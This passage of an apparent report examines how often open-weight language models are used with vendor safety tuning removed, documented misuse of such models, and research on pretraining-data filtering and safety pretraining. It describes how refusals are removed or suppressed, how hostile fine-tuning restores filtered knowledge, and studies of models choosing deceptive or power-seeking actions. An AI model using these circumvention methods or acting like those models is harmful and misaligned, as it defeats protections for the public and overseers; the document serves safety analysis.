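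Some users run models locally for privacy, which does not require removing the models' refusals. One forum member used local models in therapy work to protect patients' privacy, and an ordinary chat checkpoint would do that just as well. A user has reason to want both privacy and a model without refusals when a chat checkpoint refuses to discuss sensitive material that the user does not want to send to a company.

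The forum study shows which reasons people give but not how common each one is, because Lee and colleagues chose heavily discussed threads and people with criminal plans have little reason to explain them on Reddit. Members in the sample also tended to see little risk in misuse, arguing that bad actors would exist with or without open models.

### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of harmful use comes from commercial services. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on models from their list. Of these, 37 offered NSFW role-play, 8 offered NSFW storytelling, and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code, and some offered more than one. The researchers classed all three uses as malicious, although much erotic role-play between adults and a chatbot is legal. But one site with more than 14,000 active users had reportedly hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse,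 which is illegal. The site had begun removing them, but users were finding ways around its rules.

Criminals also discuss these models. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that referred to models in their collection. About six in ten promoted ready-made applications, and in the others, experienced users explained how to build cheaper alternatives. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where a user recommended a removal tool to someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls. It also cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. These posts show intent, but not whether the models' answers were accurate or made any crime easier.

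The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that people had fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found several models on Hugging Face that their uploaders marketed for offensive hacking. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face had removed a similar model in October.

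The parent models have also become more capable. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one current open-weight model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, with its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request. Most of the applications and forum listings described above date from 2025 or earlier and involve weaker models, so they may understate what a skilled attacker could do today with a model whose safety tuning has been removed.

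## An estimate of how much use bypasses vendor tuning

Nobody has directly measured how much use of open-weight models bypasses vendor chat tuning, and the evidence so far supports only a rough estimate. In the middle case of this report's own estimate, bypass accounts for 44% of published language-model derivatives, 20% of downloads and 4% of the tokens that open models process on OpenRouter.

| Measure of use | Low | Middle | High |
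|---|---|---|---|
| Published derivatives | 23% | 44% | 66% |
| Downloads | 9% | 20% | 31% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 1% | 4% | 18% |

### The formula

People reach a running model by several routes, and each contributes to the bypass share B according to how much use it carries:

B = sum over routes of (s × f)

Here s is the route's share of use, and f is the fraction of that route where the vendor's tuning is absent or materially weakened. The value of f is 0 for unmodified chat checkpoints, 1 for base checkpoints, and somewhere in between for derivatives. If chat checkpoints made up 70% of use, base checkpoints 10% and derivatives 20%, and the tuning were materially weakened in 30% of derivative use, B would be 10% + (20% × 30%), or 16%.

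There is no agreed threshold for "materially", so the estimate treats a derivative as weakened if it complies with harmful requests clearly more often than the vendor's chat checkpoint does. It also counts as bypass the use of models that another organisation has tuned from a base checkpoint, such as the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. Some of those models refuse many requests, so B is higher than the share of use without any safety tuning.

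### Published repositories

Chen and colleagues found 427,475 fine-tunes and adapters, 12,799 merges and 100,564 quantised copies on Hugging Face in June 2025. Many were image models, which have no chat tuning to remove. Among the 235,411 models with a valid task label, language models made up 58% of the fine-tunes and adapters, 94% of the merges and 93% of the quantised copies. If the unlabelled models have the same mix, about 353,000 of the total were language models.

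About 87,000 of these descend directly from three small base checkpoints and look mostly like bulk uploads. Without them, about 266,000 remain, of which 65% are fine-tunes, adapters or merges and 35% are quantised copies. The vendors' own releases are too few to affect the result.

For fine-tunes and adapters, let g be the fraction whose makers started from a base checkpoint, and e the fraction of the rest that the changes materially weakened. Then

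f = g + (1 − g) × e.

Nobody has measured g, and there is little evidence on e. Han and Takahashi tested seven public fine-tunes of a small Llama model and found that one had dropped to roughly the safety level of the base checkpoint. In controlled experiments, full fine-tuning often did worse and adapters usually did better. The middle case sets g at 40% and e at 25%, which makes f 55%. The low case (20% and 12.5%) gives 30%, and the high case (60% and 50%) gives 80%. The estimate uses the same values for merges, which are too few to affect it much.

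A quantised copy usually behaves like the model it came from, so f depends on which models repackagers convert. If a little under half of the copies come from other people's fine-tunes and merges, and 55% of those are weakened, f is about 25%. f is 10% in the low case and 40% in the high case.

The middle case is 65% × 55% plus 35% × 25%, or 44%. Adding the bulk uploads back in as fine-tunes of base checkpoints would raise it to 58%. Chen and colleagues' language category also includes text classifiers built on old models such as BERT, which never had chat tuning. Removing them would increase the share of quantised copies and lower the estimate.

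### Downloads

Derivatives make up 30% of the models in Chen and colleagues' data but receive only about 15% of downloads. The 15% covers every kind of model on the hub, including image generators and speech recognisers, and the figure for language models alone could be quite different. With that caution, the estimate treats the other 85% as vendor releases, of which a fraction b are base checkpoints:

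B = 0.85 × b + 0.15 × f

The earlier count of popular language models puts b between 9.3% and 26%, with 18% as a rough guess in between.

The f for derivatives should be lower here than in the repository count, because many of the derivatives that people download are quantised copies. Longpre and colleagues examined the hub's most-downloaded models and found that in 2025, quantised models received 12.2% of those downloads, models made with adapters and similar methods 8.8%, and merges 1.3%. If these groups don't overlap, quantised models account for 55% of their combined downloads. The share may be higher for language-model derivatives, because many of the adapters change the style of image generators. Assuming that 10% of the quantised models and 55% of the others are weakened, f is about 30%, which is the middle value. The low and high cases use 10% and 60%.

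The 15% is probably too high for third-party derivatives, because vendors often tag their own chat checkpoints as fine-tunes of their base checkpoints. In Chen and colleagues' totals, models with derivatives of their own received 82% of downloads, models with a declared parent received 15%, and models in either group received 88%. Models in both groups, which include popular chat checkpoints such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, therefore received about 9%. If vendors' checkpoints account for all of that 9%, third-party derivatives received only about 6% of downloads. The published totals are rounded, so the overlap is uncertain by several points.

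Other evidence suggests that 15% is too low. About a third of the derivatives in the audit of popular text models didn't declare a parent. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three repackaging organisations alone received over 22% of the downloads of models less than a year old.

### Who made the models that hosts serve

OpenRouter's records cover hosted use, which download counts mostly miss. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, totals the tokens that each open-model developer's models processed between November 2024 and November 2025. The ten largest developers account for 33.8 trillion tokens, led by DeepSeek with 14.4 trillion, Qwen with 5.6 trillion and Meta with 4.0 trillion.

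Nine of the ten train their own models. The exception is TNG Technology Consulting, a German company known for merging DeepSeek models. Its models account for 1.13 trillion tokens, or 3.3% of the total. DeepSeek had already tuned the models used in those merges, so the merged models probably keep some of DeepSeek's refusals.

The June 2026 rankings are consistent with this. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) lists the five models with the most tokens on OpenRouter that month. Four came from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax. The fifth, Owl Alpha, was a "stealth" model whose developer had not revealed its identity, so its lineage is unknown.

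These names are good but incomplete evidence that hosts serve vendors' chat checkpoints unchanged. Aubakirova and colleagues had records of which model and host handled each request, but they could not inspect the weights. Some hosts serve quantised copies, which normally keep most of the tuning. If a host quietly loaded a modified version, the records would still show the vendor's model name. Hosts have little reason to do that for a popular model, since customers expect the performance the vendor advertised.

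In the low case, TNG's 3.3% is the only third-party use, and 30% of it is weakened. In the middle case, the third-party share is 8%, to allow for smaller developers, whose totals the study doesn't list. In the high case, ten more third parties each processed almost as many tokens as Google, which ranked tenth with 0.82 trillion. Third parties would then account for 22% of the tokens, and if 80% of that use were weakened, B would be 18%. This is a generous upper bound, since totals usually keep falling further down such a ranking.

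The estimate may already be out of date. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). This total includes closed models, but it is about six times what the ten largest open-model developers' models processed in the study's 13 months. Two DeepSeek models ranked first and second for the fifth week in a row. If vendors' releases drove most of the growth, the share of OpenRouter use that bypasses vendor tuning is now lower than in 2025.

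OpenRouter is also only part of the hosted market. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, in August 2026. Lambert (2026) follows the hosting companies Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI in *How big is the open model economy today?*, and calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Lambert had not seen large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft break down their usage by model type. Companies also pay hosts to run models they have fine-tuned privately. Those models don't appear in OpenRouter's public rankings, so bypass could be more common across hosting as a whole.

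### What people use hosted open models for

Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter in 2025, and programming made up 15% to 20%. For Chinese open models, role-play made up about 33%, and programming and technology together made up 39%.

These percentages come from a small and unusual sample. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from users who had agreed to share data in exchange for a discount. An automatic classifier from Google read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The role-play category combines role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue, so it doesn't show how much of the use was sexual. Aubakirova and colleagues excluded prompts that fitted no category from most of their analyses, which may inflate the other categories' shares.

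Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the popularity of role-play partly to open models being less constrained by content filters. The vendor's tuning may still be in place, because a third-party host may run the vendor's chat checkpoint without the filters used on the vendor's own service, and a user can write a system message that asks for darker fiction. Role-play traffic would also include hobbyists' fine-tunes, which is a reason to take the high case seriously. By late 2025, open models from outside China handled 43% of all role-play tokens on OpenRouter, compared with an average of 13.7% of overall traffic over the year.

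The mix has probably shifted towards programming since then. Shrivastava, summarising a Mozilla report, writes that open models handle a disproportionate amount of work for coding assistants and agents. Dataconomy quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer as saying that American companies use Chinese open models especially heavily in agents. In Mozilla's survey, 30% of developers who chose open models gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy. Neither reason requires a model with weaker refusals.

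An agent can use thousands of tokens on one task, so token totals give it much more weight than a person who asks a short question. Programming requests in the 2025 data often had more than 20,000 tokens of input. OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending. In the June 2026 figures, open models led in tokens, while American companies with closed models led in requests. The 4% in the middle case is therefore a share of the text that models process, and the share of people affected could be higher or lower.

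### Which assumptions matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Measure | Assumption | Range tried | Resulting bypass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published derivatives | Fine-tunes, adapters and merges without intact vendor tuning | 30–80% | 28–61% |
| Published derivatives | Quantised copies without intact vendor tuning | 10–40% | 39–50% |
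| Downloads | Base checkpoints' share of vendor releases | 9.3–26% | 12–27% |
| Downloads | Derivatives without intact vendor tuning | 10–60% | 17–24% |
| Downloads | Derivatives' share of all downloads | 6–25% | 19–21% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Third-party models' share of open-model tokens | 3–22% | 2–12% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Third-party models without intact vendor tuning | 30–80% | 2–6% |

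The base-checkpoint share affects the download estimate about twice as much as the fraction of weakened derivatives does, and it is also the easiest input to improve. Hugging Face could settle it by publishing downloads for each vendor's base and chat checkpoints, with automated traffic removed. Doubt about the 15% figure hardly matters in the middle case, where base checkpoints are 18% of vendor downloads and 30% of derivatives are weakened, because moving some downloads between vendor checkpoints and derivatives changes the result little. If 60% of derivatives were weakened, the same doubt would matter more, and the estimate would range from 21% to 29%.

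For repositories, the result depends mostly on how many developers start from base checkpoints, which anyone with Hugging Face's lineage data could estimate.

The download and token estimates can't simply be averaged, because downloads are better evidence about people who run models themselves, and tokens measure hosted use. The combined bypass share depends on how much use is hosted, which nobody knows. If hosts processed nine-tenths of all open-model tokens, and the download estimate held for the rest, the share would be about 6%. If hosts processed half, it would be 12%.

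### Why repositories suggest so much more bypass

Counting repositories gives an unused model the same weight as one that millions use. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 152 million downloads but counts as one repository. A hobbyist who publishes ten test versions of a fine-tune adds ten to the count, even if nobody else downloads them.

Chen and colleagues' totals work out to an average of about 500 downloads for a derivative and about 28,000 for a model that others have built on. When they divided each lineage into three equal parts, models in the first part averaged 469,382 downloads and those in the last part averaged 1,029.

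Hugging Face reports that about half of the models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads, and that the 200 most popular receive 49.6% of all downloads. The second figure may be a misreading, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they collected by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Either way, well under 1% of models receive about half of all downloads.

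Repository counts are still useful for measuring how many modified versions exist and how many people know how to make them, which matters to someone who wants an unusual version. But they are a poor guide to what a typical user runs.

### The average user and someone seeking harm

The bypass share helps estimate how often ordinary users encounter a model with weak refusals. These users include a customer of a company whose chatbot lost its refusals during fine-tuning, and a teenager using a role-play app built on a merged model. Neither chose to avoid the vendor's tuning, and both are better off if the share falls.

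Someone who wants to cause harm can choose the version that refuses least. Suppose that vendors' chat checkpoints comply with 15% of harmful requests and the average bypass model complies with 60%. With a bypass share of 20%, the average across all use is 24%. Halving the bypass share would reduce that average to 19.5%, but a person who downloads a safety-removed model would still have one that complies with, say, 80% of harmful requests, as long as one copy remains available.

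The average user's exposure is the sum of w × c over all versions, where w is a version's share of use and c is the fraction of harmful requests it answers. For someone seeking harm, the relevant quantity is the largest value of c × k among the versions that person can run, where k is the version's capability. This quantity does not depend on shares of use. A determined misuser may also not appear in the data, since one download is enough for years of offline use.

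Many people fall between these cases. Someone with a passing interest in fraud may try whatever model a desktop program offers first and give up if it refuses. Application developers seem to choose models with safety measures removed partly because they are easy to install, so defaults and small obstacles probably affect casual misusers too. The popularity of weakened versions matters for casual misusers because popular versions are easier to find.

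### Weighting by capability

Download totals mostly reflect small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the median Hugging Face download in 2025, across all types of model, was of a model with 406 million parameters. A model of that size with weakened safeguards may produce offensive text, but it is unlikely to give reliable help with a difficult attack.

One crude correction is to multiply each model's downloads by its parameter count. Across the 70 models in Lambert and Brand's lists, this leaves the base-checkpoint share almost unchanged, at 9% of the weighted total. But most of that comes from Llama-3.1-405B, whose downloads are probably mostly automated. Without it, the share falls below 2%, because almost all the other very large models in the lists are chat checkpoints. Parameter count is an imperfect guide to capability, since newer models often outperform older ones several times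 their size, but it is clear enough that weighting by capability lowers the base-checkpoint share once Llama-3.1-405B is excluded.

OpenRouter's token counts are already weighted towards more capable models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones during 2025, although they note that people often run small models on their own machines, which OpenRouter's data doesn't cover. The low bypass share on OpenRouter is therefore consistent with the weighted download figures. Most use of the strongest open models appears to be through chat checkpoints that still have the vendor's tuning.

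This is reassuring about average exposure but is weak evidence about determined misuse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general capability index in September 2026, and estimated the typical lag at about four months. Someone who removes such a model's refusals therefore has roughly the capability of the best closed models from a few months earlier, minus whatever ability the removal damages. The hardware is expensive, but anyone can rent it by the hour. Measures that only make the most popular version safer don't affect this person. An effective measure has to reduce what every available version can do, or make the versions with the weakest safeguards harder to obtain.

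## Safety through pretraining data

Everyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its pretraining, whether they start from the base checkpoint, the chat checkpoint or a copy whose refusals someone has removed. A vendor can use this by leaving hazardous material out of the pretraining text, so that the model never learns it, or by adding examples of good behaviour. Leaving out specialised knowledge has held up under far more later training than refusals usually survive, at least in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but it fails when a user supplies the missing information. Adding good examples makes base checkpoints behave better, and much of the effect survives ordinary fine-tuning, but there is little evidence that it survives a deliberate attempt to remove it.

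### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of removing knowledge. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models from scratch, some with text on biology that might help someone build a weapon and some without it. As a stand-in for truly dangerous material, they used 24,453 scientific papers on subjects such as dual-use virology, which other researchers had collected for safety tests.

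The first of their filter's two stages was a keyword search. A language model extracted specialised terms from the papers, and the team kept a term only if, in a comparison with general biology papers, the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The search flagged any document that contained at least two of the 6,178 remaining terms, or 8.4% of the web documents.

The second stage was a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that checked the flagged documents and restored those that appeared harmless. The keyword search is fast enough to run on every document, and the slower classifier has to process only the documents that the search flags.

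Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included scientific papers and worked instructions. The "strong" filter used only the keyword search and removed everything it flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the web text but added the classifier for the final mixture, which cut the share of documents removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the number of training tokens the same for all models.

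Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took only 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. The filter used a larger share of GPU time. Running it occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours, which is about a fifth of the 15,600 needed for a training run. But a vendor can filter a dataset once and train many models on it. The team did all its pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

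### What the filtered models still knew

To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a published set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model can do well on it without knowing much biology, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that presented the options separately and compared the probability the model assigned to each. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

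| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages on all the data | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but when the options were shown, they scored about half as far above chance as the unfiltered model. Some of that advantage over guessing may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which would explain why it disappeared without the options. The filtered models may also have learned some real knowledge from documents the filter missed.

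Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. With a single training run per filter, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. The questions test facts, so they don't show whether a model could help someone through a long laboratory project.

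### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what the filter had kept out. Their longest attack fine-tuned the models on two passes through the full collection of hazardous papers, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps. The best safeguards added to unfiltered models after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

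The same amount of training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, as measured by their scores on the hazardous questions. This matters because many builders weaken refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on customer-support conversations won't also teach it virology.

The protection is weaker against someone who tries to teach the model the missing knowledge. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, about 0.2% of the GPU time used for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a person who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker might spend less, since that sum includes writing test questions they don't need, or more, since truly dangerous material may be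 much harder to collect than published papers.

The team also tried training models on false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the final stage of training. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

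### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

Models trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still understand a scientific text and draw on it even though they lacked the facts themselves.

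Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, stopped models from using the abstracts and worked alongside filtering. But every combination of defences failed when the team first fine-tuned the model on hazardous papers and then gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the information could read it without help. This is fair for a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing for a model working as an agent, which can find dozens of papers, compare their methods and explain them to someone who could not have followed them alone. Models now do this routinely, so filtering protects less than it would have when they mostly answered questions from memory.

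### Does filtering work at larger scale?

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

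Of the six classifiers Anthropic tested, the most accurate was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful, but it did not work best as a filter. When Anthropic used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions, scores on the weapons questions rose slightly. The test documents were written by AI and may have differed too much from real web pages to show which classifier would filter best. Anthropic did not determine how well the filtered models would resist fine-tuning.

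Later experiments offer some evidence about scale, though on smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and withheld medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases. The second method could keep a news story in the training data but hide its sentence about a disease.

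Removing whole documents and hiding individual words and phrases both worked better as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Hiding words and phrases reduced that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. It also did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

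The results on resistance to fine-tuning are less encouraging for document filtering, which Deep Ignorance used. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until they were back at the unfiltered model's level. This took only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, compared with 13 times as much after hiding words and phrases.

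*DETER* (2026) reports much smaller absolute amounts. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, the protection from filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens of training on medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Adding training steps that push the model away from predicting medical text raised this to 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two studies measured different things. *DETER* measured how well the model predicts medical text, which can probably improve quickly as the model picks up the style of research papers, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested the model on factual questions.

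Models of proteins show a similar trend with size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins but no worse at others, and the effect was generally greater in larger models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports, however, that harmful knowledge may persist after filtering in open-weight biology models such as Evo 2, which is trained on DNA, and that common techniques can recover it.

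None of these language-model experiments went beyond 6.9 billion parameters, and filtering could be less effective for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search caught about 98% of hazardous documents in their tests. Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 33 times as many as their models. If hazardous text were equally common in both datasets, a filter that missed 2% of it would leave Qwen2.5 with about two-thirds as much as was in the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model's training data. Larger models also tend to learn more from each document. However, trends in the smaller experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, and Rathi and Radford found that a vendor can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively. Only a test comparing a much larger filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one would resolve this.

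### Why base checkpoints refuse

Pretraining already shapes the behaviour of many models whose vendors never described it as a safety measure. In the tests described earlier, base checkpoints refused from under a third to nearly all of the harmful requests. The refusals are also selective, as the base models in *base llms refuse too* refused only 3% of harmless requests, the same rate as the chat models.

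Instruction data in pretraining is one likely reason that base models refuse requests. The Qwen2 technical report, as quoted in the discussion under *base llms refuse too*, says that Alibaba mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. If those earlier models refused requests in that text, the new one would have learned to refuse too. Instruction-like data also made up about a fifth of the final training mixture in Deep Ignorance, where the team included it to make its models familiar with the format of the tests.

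Models also learn to refuse from refusals on the ordinary web. Meta's first Llama model trained on text from before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't have learned from ChatGPT's answers, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests. In many of its refusals, it said it didn't understand or didn't know how, as a confused person might. A commenter found that Pythia-12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant.

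These refusals depend heavily on context. Wang and colleagues found that the base checkpoint Olmo-3-7B can separate harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as its chat versions, but whether it does depends on how its reply begins. How well a base checkpoint refuses may therefore vary with the program that runs it.

Refusals learned in pretraining are also not necessarily harder to remove than those learned in chat tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the same internal signal controlled refusals in its Gemma and Qwen models before and after chat tuning, and that suppressing this signal almost eliminated refusals even in the base models. Chat tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. Someone who starts from a recent Qwen base checkpoint may get a model that refuses many direct requests, but those refusals are probably vulnerable to the same methods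 as refusals from the vendor's tuning.

### Teaching refusals during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to build refusals in on purpose. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that classifiers had rated for harm from 0 to 5. They rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the context and risks, rather than discarding everything harmful. For example, a caption on a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child.

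The team rewrote the worst passages as dialogues in which one person asks for help with something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics involved. They also inserted a special token throughout harmful passages so that the model would learn to distinguish them from other text.

The resulting base checkpoint complied with 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for one trained on ordinary web text. Chat tuning with safety examples brought both close to zero, so a test of the finished chat models would have shown almost no difference. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with about 8%.

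Maini and colleagues repeated the test while adding one kind of training data at a time:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful passages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With ethics articles added | 20.0% |
| With warning labels added | about 8% |

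Removing harmful text from the pretraining data made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful requests hasn't learned how to respond to them. Adding examples of appropriate responses made the model safer.

For a downloaded copy, 20% is a more cautious figure than 8%. Maini and colleagues designed the warning labels to work with a text generation method that checks at each step how likely the model is to produce the label next and drops the riskiest continuations. That method is part of the software that runs the model, so a user can leave it out.

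The effect is also less durable against deliberate attacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Attacks that put several examples of harmful answers in the prompt also worked.

Pretraining a model for safety may make it refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found that their model was more helpful than the ordinary one on harmless requests that sound harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), however, gives examples of the model refusing to plan a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and to design an advertisement for nappies. The paper instead proposes adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. This cut the share of harmful prompts that a base checkpoint completed from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second version.

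### Training on stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves worse because its pretraining data contains so much text about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave each thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

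The team trained one version on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The training data for the other two included extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced similar choices and acted either badly or well. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, stories and so on. The table shows how often each base checkpoint picked the bad action.

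| Pretraining data | Scenarios the extra documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is more informative. The team had produced thousands of documents for each scenario in the left-hand column, so the model could have scored well there by learning the right answers to specific questions. The drop from 40% to 6% on other scenarios suggests that the model learned something more general about how an AI assistant behaves.

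Part of the gap survived chat tuning. Tice and colleagues tuned all four models on the same set of more than two million conversations, including about 150,000 safety examples. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model pretrained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The tuning focused on refusing harmful users rather than on AI deception, so a vendor that tuned directly for these scenarios might close the gap. The model pretrained with good examples also kept making better choices after further harmless training.

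The extra documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. O'Brien, who worked on both studies, confirms that models trained with these documents were no better protected when the team fine-tuned them on risky advice. Someone who trains such a model on bad examples can therefore still make it misaligned.

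Documents added at the very end of training gave most of the benefit. Half a billion tokens of good examples, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text in the last 1% of training, gave a rate of 15.2% after chat tuning, compared with 13.2% for ten times as many examples spread throughout. The examples lowered the average score across seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Scores on two tests of everyday science and physical reasoning fell by 11 points each when the examples were spread throughout training, but adding them later avoided most of this drop.

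The scenarios are simple two-way choices, and a model that picks the right option in them might still act differently over a long task. They also don't test whether the model would refuse to help a person commit fraud. This kind of pretraining might make the model less likely to deceive users who skip the vendor's chat tuning, but there is no evidence yet that it would make the model refuse more often.

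### Which hazards filtering suits

The two lines of research seem to disagree about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that how well it works depends on what a vendor is trying to prevent. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't work the facts out. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text about people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

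This is a sensible hypothesis, but the evidence is mixed. Removing discussion of AI improved Tice and colleagues' model, but by much less than adding good examples did. The hypothesis still suggests that filtering could do something about weapons but very little about harassment, scams or sexual content.

Even for weapons, hazardous and useful knowledge overlap. The terms on O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist include "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. In their more varied test, 56% of the documents that the keyword search flagged were harmless. The share is probably higher on the open web, because hazardous papers are rarer there than in the test, where they made up over a third of the documents. The classifier reduces these errors but may let more hazardous text through. A vendor that sells to hospitals or drug companies has a reason to filter less.

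Deciding how much pretraining data to filter out is also hard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether a model could learn dangerous skills from documents that are individually harmless. Cybersecurity is a likely case, since finding and fixing bugs takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. Removing that knowledge would also remove many of the abilities people use coding models for.

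Vendors can also use the same tools to remove knowledge for political reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety research can help censors, notes that keyword filters can easily delete specific facts or historical events. A user who objects to what a vendor left out has no easy way to restore it.

### Who can act

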